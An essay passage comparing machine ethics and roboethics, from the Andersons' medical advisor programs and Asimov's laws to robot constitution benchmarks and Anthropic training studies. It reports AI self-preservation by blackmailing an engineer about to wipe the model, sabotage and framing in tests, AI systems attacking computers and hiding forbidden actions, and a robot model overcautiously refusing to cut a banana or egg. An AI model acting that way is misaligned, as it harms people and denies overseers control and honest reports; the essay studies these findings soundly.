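The Andersons then used the same rule in EthEl, a prototype that reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could cause, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take to occur. As time passes, the scores change until the rule favours a reminder. If the patient ignores it, the scores keep changing until the rule favours telling the doctor. EthEl acts on its own conclusions, and the Andersons thought it met the minimum standard for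 an explicit ethical agent. They planned to compare their machines' decisions with those of a trained ethicist but had not yet done so.

Others have since tried to cover more kinds of dilemma. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on various moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

### Hibbard's complaint about learning

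In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison complained that every symposium paper on how to build ethical machines relied on logic, except Guarini's on neural networks. He thought the most important kind of learning was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which behaviour brings it rewards, and that none of the papers considered putting ethics into it. Hibbard was not a neutral critic, since the organisers had rejected his own paper, though they invited him to present a poster.

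He also exaggerated. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a household robot that would use probabilities and utilities to choose the safest action, such as mopping the kitchen when nobody was likely to walk through it. Rzepka and Araki's program counted words on web pages. But his main complaint was fair, because neither proposal made reinforcement learning central.

Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine learns its own model of the world, including which actions lead to rewards, and that this model may override any ethical rules stated in logic. He had argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that laws are always ambiguous and need intelligent judges, but that they are no safeguard if the machines are the judges, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm human judges. In the rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*,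 Hibbard (2005) therefore wanted the machine to be rewarded for the long-term happiness of all humans, with priority for the least happy.

Critics of that proposal suggested that such machines might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard thought this absurd because a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than we do. But a machine could recognise that a doll isn't happy and still make more dolls if its reward depended on smiles.

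The Andersons' programs cannot settle the matter, because MedEthEx has no other goals for its ethical rule to restrain, and the Andersons treated fitting ethics into a machine's general behaviour as a separate challenge. Later researchers took up Hibbard's kind of learning. According to IEAI's *METHAD*, a project page from an ethics institute in Munich, the METHAD team tested reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour.

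### Susan Anderson's case against the Three Laws

An advisor like MedEthEx only has to consider how people should treat each other. A machine that guides its own behaviour also needs to know whether its own interests count. Susan Anderson thought this would be very hard to determine, and gave that difficulty as the best reason for building advisors first. In *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, a revised version of her symposium paper, Susan Anderson (2007) argues that the Three Laws are unsatisfactory whether or not robots have moral standing. People had often told her that these laws were the right rules for autonomous machines.

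She thought Asimov had rejected the Three Laws in his story "The Bicentennial Man". Its hero, Andrew, is a household robot who carves wood, earns money from it and persuades a court to grant him freedom, but he still has to follow the laws. On his way to the library, some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and he cannot defend himself without risking harm to them, which the First Law forbids. A member of the family he once served arrives in time to stop them.

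Anderson argued that if Andrew has moral standing, the laws make him a slave. She reviewed the characteristics that philosophers have thought necessary for moral standing or rights. Bentham and Peter Singer required the capacity to suffer, and Kant required self-consciousness. Michael Tooley held that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would further. Andrew seems to meet all these requirements. He says he enjoys his woodwork, he quivers when the bullies threaten him, and he tells the judge that he wishes to be free.

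The argument is convincing about Andrew, but he is a fictional character, and Asimov could simply give him feelings and desires. Anderson admitted that a sceptic could always say a real robot had been programmed to talk as if it had them. Her conclusion is therefore conditional, but still useful. The laws demand obedience from every robot, so they would be unjust to any robot that had moral standing.

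Andrew's wish for freedom also matters. Hibbard imagined machines that want nothing except to serve humans well. By Tooley's test, a robot incapable of any interest in freedom would have no right to it, and the comparison with slavery would be weaker. One could reply that the designer did wrong earlier, by creating a being that could not want to be free.

The other half of the argument supposes that robots have no moral standing. Anderson turned to Kant, who believed that we owe nothing to animals directly but should not mistreat them, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. She applied this to robots that resemble humans in appearance or function. The Three Laws leave such robots defenceless, so people can abuse them and may then abuse each other. Kant would still have let us use robots for our own purposes, as we use working dogs, if we did not mistreat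 them.

This half depends on the empirical claim that abusing a humanlike robot makes people treat other people worse, which Anderson supported only with Kant's opinion and the story. In the story, the bullies torment Andrew and then insult the man who comes to rescue him. Even if that had really happened, it wouldn't show that abusing the robot made them worse, since bullies may be unpleasant to robots and people alike. Testing the claim would require comparing how people treat others after abusing a humanlike robot with how similar people who haven't abused one treat others.

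In the notes to the later version, Anderson acknowledged that she did not necessarily agree with Kant that robots like Andrew lack moral standing. She also accepted that the Three Laws, strictly speaking, don't give humans permission to do anything, but she thought it natural to read them as encouraging a permissive attitude when no other rules protect robots.

The second concession weakens her case considerably. A legislature could ban people from tormenting robots and leave the Three Laws as they are, much as cruelty laws protect animals that cannot refuse an order. Manufacturers could make robots look and act less like people, since Kant's argument depends on the resemblance. Or they could change the Second Law so that a robot may refuse a pointless order to destroy itself, which would have saved Andrew from the bullies.

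## Where the two positions disagree and what the evidence shows

### Few direct exchanges

Veruggio and the Andersons do not seem to have answered each other in print before 2011. Veruggio had knowingly set machine ethics aside. In the introduction to their 2011 collection, the Andersons described ethics for people who use machines as another domain of applied human ethics, which Veruggio could have accepted as a description of his own work.

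The two groups also drew on some of the same people. Floridi and Hall, whose views the Roadmap had listed, both wrote chapters for the Andersons' book. In the same year, Veruggio, Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos edited a special issue on roboethics that included a machine ethics paper by Thomas Powers, who had proposed the Kantian machine in 2006. The editors summarised his approach as incremental, with people engineering robots and giving them ethical approval at the same time.

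Some people don't fit neatly on either side. Winfield helped write the British principles, but he also models simple ethical behaviour in machines to find out whether it can be done. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he says he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Bruce McLaren, Helen Seville and Deborah Field contributed to the Andersons' book although they were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions themselves. The founders mostly divided up the subject rather than quarrelling over it, but their positions conflict on several points.

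### Schemes that include both fields

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, first published in 2006, Peter Asaro, then at Rutgers University, distinguished three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean: how people can act ethically through robots, how to design robots that act ethically, and how people and robots ought to treat each other. He tried early on to bring all three under one framework, because each raises the question of how to distribute responsibility among people and machines that work together. He criticised Allen's moral Turing test but did not cite Veruggio or the Andersons.

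Asaro also thought of moral agency as a continuum. We already treat children as partial moral agents, who cannot sign contracts and are not fully responsible for what they do. Robots might likewise pass through several stages:

- A robot with moral significance makes choices that matter morally, such as overriding a dangerous command, without recognising that they do.
- A robot with moral intelligence uses values or principles that people have built into it.
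- A robot with dynamic moral intelligence learns new ethical lessons or develops its own ethical system.
- A fully autonomous moral agent has rights and responsibilities, and may need consciousness or the ability to feel pain.

Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos proposed three levels in 2011. The first is roboethics. The second, which they called robot ethics or machine ethics, is the code of conduct that designers implement in a robot's artificial intelligence. The third is the ethics of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose, and only such a robot would have responsibilities or rights. A year later Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney again distinguished three meanings, and defined the second very broadly. They argued that if a robot has any autonomy, its programmers must have given it some code to follow, and that this is in effect its moral code, even though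 the robot is unaware of it.

The schemes differ more than they appear to. Asaro's third topic includes how people should treat robots, while Veruggio's third level is a morality the robot chooses for itself. Asaro expected robots to approach full moral agency gradually. Veruggio made conscience and freedom a separate level and denied that better imitation eventually turns a machine into a person, so in his view progress on the second level would not bring a robot to the third.

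Veruggio also ranks his levels, because roboethics supplies the guidelines for what robots may do. Operto (2018), in *Elementi di roboetica*, describes machine ethics as derived from roboethics. The Andersons presented machine ethics as a new field, but this difference is largely about names. MedEthEx learned from answers that ethicists had worked out, and Veruggio would have counted the ethicists' deliberation as roboethics.

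### One care robot, classified twice

Imagine a care robot whose patient refuses a pill. In version A, the robot follows a fixed rule: it reminds the patient twice and then calls a nurse. In version B, it estimates how much harm the missed dose could do, weighs that against the patient's autonomy, and decides whether to remind, wait or call. The founders draw the border of machine ethics in different places:

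| Scheme | Version A, fixed rule | Version B, weighs duties |
|---|---|---|
| The Andersons | Computer ethics | Machine ethics |
| Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos | Second level (machine ethics) | Second level (machine ethics) |
| Asaro | Moral significance | Moral intelligence |

The Andersons hold that the designer of version A has done all the ethical thinking. Veruggio and his co-editors say both robots have machine ethics, because both carry a code of conduct that people chose. So when someone says that a robot "has machine ethics", a follower of Veruggio may picture a simple lockout, while a follower of the Andersons may picture a program like EthEl.

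The two versions might behave identically for months. If the designer has foreseen every situation, a long enough list of fixed rules can reproduce any weighing of duties. The difference starts to matter in situations the designer did not foresee. For example, the patient might refuse the pill because it looks different from yesterday's and may be the wrong one. Version A would still remind her twice. Version B might do better, but only if it can recognise that the possible harm now comes from taking the pill.

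### Whether good design by people is enough

Both sides accept that designers cannot foresee everything. Operto reports that the Roadmap's editors and the partners in the European project Ethicbots both concluded that designers, manufacturers and users cannot precisely predict what a learning robot will do in a changeable human environment. Veruggio and Operto inferred that people must restrain such robots and take responsibility for them. Operto regards the idea of a robot that "decides" as part of an ideology inherited from old stories such as that of the Golem. The Andersons inferred instead that the robot needs principles it can apply to unexpected situations.

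These conclusions are partly compatible, since people who write good principles for a robot are also designing it well. The disagreement is over how much to leave to the robot's judgement, which may depend on its job. Asaro thought a self-driving car could be technically sophisticated but morally simple. It has to obey traffic laws, which presumably don't contradict each other, so it needs no ethical theory. A hospital robot that dispenses drugs can also follow a simple rule, such as serving patients in order of arrival. But if an epidemic makes a drug scarce, we might want the robot to compare patients' needs, and reasonable people disagree about how to do that.

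Adam Poulsen, lead author on the 2019 reply, made a similar distinction within medicine. A surgical robot needs to be safe, and ethical deliberation during an operation could hurt the patient. A care robot has to adapt to each patient's values, so Poulsen would let it reason ethically, but only in situations that people have defined in advance.

A robot with fixed rules can also stop and ask someone. There is time for this when the decision is about a pill, but not when a car is about to crash, and a robot that asks too often saves nobody any work. The value of the Andersons' alternative depends on whether machines can apply a principle to cases that the people who wrote it never considered. In 2006 there was almost no evidence on this beyond the 14 cases that MedEthEx had not been trained on, but language models have since made it possible to test written principles on a larger scale.

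### Robot constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws partly because nobody knew how to program a rule written in English. A model that reads English can receive the rules along with its instructions. The team calls such a set of rules a constitution.

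The ASIMOV benchmark is a set of tests built from photographs of homes and offices, reports of injuries from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. For the photographs, one model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and another edited it into the image. A typical question describes a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

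The researchers compared 339 constitutions, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. People had written some of them, including the Three Laws. A model had generated others by proposing rules against the dangers in the pictures. In some cases the model then amended the rules by inventing a situation in which a rule fails, adding an exception, and repeating the process. In an "adversarial" mode, the researchers also told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. These are some of the results:

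| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement from 58.6% to the top average of 84.3% comes from the adversarial mode. In normal mode, the same constitution adds only about four points, and even that comparison is slightly unfair, because without a constitution the researchers had to ask the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. The model had most of its moral competence before it received any principles, which fits Rzepka and Araki's idea that robots could learn common sense from web pages. Detailed principles mattered most when the model's own judgement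 had been turned against them, so they seem more like a safeguard than a source of ethical understanding.

Some evidence suggests that the rules carry over to new situations. The generated constitutions came only from the pictures, but one with six rules raised Gemini's score on the hospital injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%. People had labelled only 163 of those questions, so Gemini's gain amounts to about eight answers. The Three Laws, used as a constitution, lowered Gemini's score to 87.6%.

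The failures resemble the ones Asimov wrote about. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it was following a rule to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues attributed the banana refusal to a lack of common sense, but considered the egg objection a moral judgement on which people differ.

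People supplied the labels that defined what counted as right in this experiment, and Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit any constitution before a robot uses it. Because laws and cultures differ, they do not recommend a universal constitution. Veruggio raised the same differences as a concern about selling robots worldwide. So the study supports the Andersons' claim that a machine can apply general principles to particular cases, and Veruggio's claim that people have to settle the principles. It provides less evidence about unsupervised robots, because nearly all the scores measure judgements about a described or pictured instruction, not a robot's conduct over a working day.

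Physical situations are harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which adds video and limits specific to a particular robot's body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every leading model in that test broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer systems have since replaced. A robot may have a rule against lifting more than its arm can hold and still misjudge the weight of a box. Google DeepMind also supplements principles with other safeguards. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), its robots reason about safety before they act and also trigger separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions, which combines versions A and B of the pill example.

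### Teaching a model reasons

Developers can put a constitution in a model's instructions for it to consult, or train the model on the principles so that it no longer needs the text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the second approach at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to wipe it is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail the engineer.

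The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another set of examples worked even better for its size. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, much as MedEthEx advises a health worker. A small number of these conversations brought misconduct close to zero, although the tests required the model to act for itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. In a separate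 experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on cases like the tests did not improve behaviour on broader audits, but the advice did. This is the best support so far for the Andersons' belief that a machine needs the reasons as well as the right answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in how to behave, but first had them study documents about different written specifications. The models could develop different values, so the written principles affected what they learned from the same examples.

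But these models may not be explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. Kutasov and colleagues measured what Claude did and read the explanations it gave, but they did not establish that it calculated its choice from a principle. They also admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. A fluent model can give a good justification that played no part in its decision, and such a justification would not have satisfied the Andersons.

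*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a later assessment from the same company, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team therefore studies what happens inside the models, partly to find out afterwards why one misbehaved, which is much the same reason Veruggio wanted a black box in every robot.

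The two Anthropic reports are consistent, because a method can work on several new tests and still fail elsewhere. They suggest that principles help in some unfamiliar situations but not reliably enough to replace outside controls. People at Anthropic decided what the constitution should contain, even though Claude wrote most of the training examples.

A field trial could settle whether good design is enough without giving robots ethical principles. Researchers would give the same job to two groups of robots, one with fixed rules and a duty to call for help, the other with principles to apply. Judges who did not know which group a robot belonged to would count the harms and needless calls for help in situations that neither design team had foreseen. If the robots with fixed rules did as well as the others, Veruggio's restraints would suffice for that job. If they did harm or kept stopping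 where the others coped, the Andersons would be right about that job. The answer could easily differ between a pharmacy and a battlefield.

### Whether ethical machines give people an excuse

Asaro feared that people would be tempted to treat robots as moral agents too early, and so avoid responsibility for what they do with robots. He compared robots to institutions, where an official who follows a policy can deflect complaints and needn't feel personally responsible for a harsh decision. People could avoid blame in the same way by using a robot that follows "its" ethics. Asaro preferred to start from legal liability, because the law already holds corporations responsible without first deciding whether they are moral agents.

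Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticized the case for ethical machines more broadly in a paper published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. They examined six reasons for building artificial moral agents: that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than humans, and would help us understand morality. They also distinguished between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and warns of a possible heart attack, where lives depend on the system but a human makes the final decision.

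Poulsen and colleagues replied in 2019. Each author or pair of authors answered separately, and they did not all give the same reasons. The Andersons accepted the distinction. They considered it inevitable that people would build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they thought such machines would need ethics. Fabio Fossa argued that if a job requires moral agency when a person does it, anyone who hands it to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, whether they mean to or not.

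The Andersons' view of responsibility was very close to Veruggio's. They considered it a good thing that their machines could not be morally responsible, and wanted a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. Fossa shared Veruggio's concern that words such as "agency" and "morality" mislead people when applied to machines, but he thought discussing the change of meaning could help machine ethics.

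This removes most of the theoretical disagreement. But Asaro's warning is a prediction about how people will behave, and the Andersons' good intentions cannot refute it, since a manufacturer's lawyer is free to ignore them. In one small counterexample from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues write freely about Claude's ethics and values but trace the blackmail largely to gaps in their company's training. However, that was a research report, and a company facing a large claim for damages might give a different explanation.

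Researchers could test the prediction by describing the same accident to two groups of people, telling one that the robot followed its safety settings and the other that it made an ethical decision. If the second group blamed the manufacturer less or awarded lower damages, Asaro's worry would be justified. Court records and companies' statements after real accidents would be better evidence.

### Which work should come first

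Veruggio wanted roboethics to come first, but by 2011 the Andersons had concluded from their work with the reminder robot that machine ethics was already overdue. They quoted the Royal Academy of Engineering's warning that programmers should not be left to decide ethical issues, which is consistent with Veruggio's position. The Andersons wanted ethicists involved but did not want to wait for general agreement.

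Recent practice fits Powers's incremental approach better than a strict order. At Google DeepMind, a model proposed rules, the tests exposed bad ones, and people were to edit the result before any robot used it. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that generated constitutions can draw attention to inconsistent values that need public debate, as with the egg. If so, work on machines can contribute to the human deliberation that Veruggio wanted first. But so far the participants are mostly researchers and paid or volunteer labellers, a much narrower group than the society Veruggio had in mind.

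Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. It would favour Veruggio's order if developers who began with a narrow set of agreed principles repeatedly had to withdraw their robots because the public rejected those principles. If public deliberation kept producing guidelines that were too vague for engineers to use until someone tried to build them into a robot, that would support the Andersons' order. Such findings could not settle how much money and attention robot builders' conduct deserves compared with robots' decisions, because that also depends on which harms people most want to prevent.
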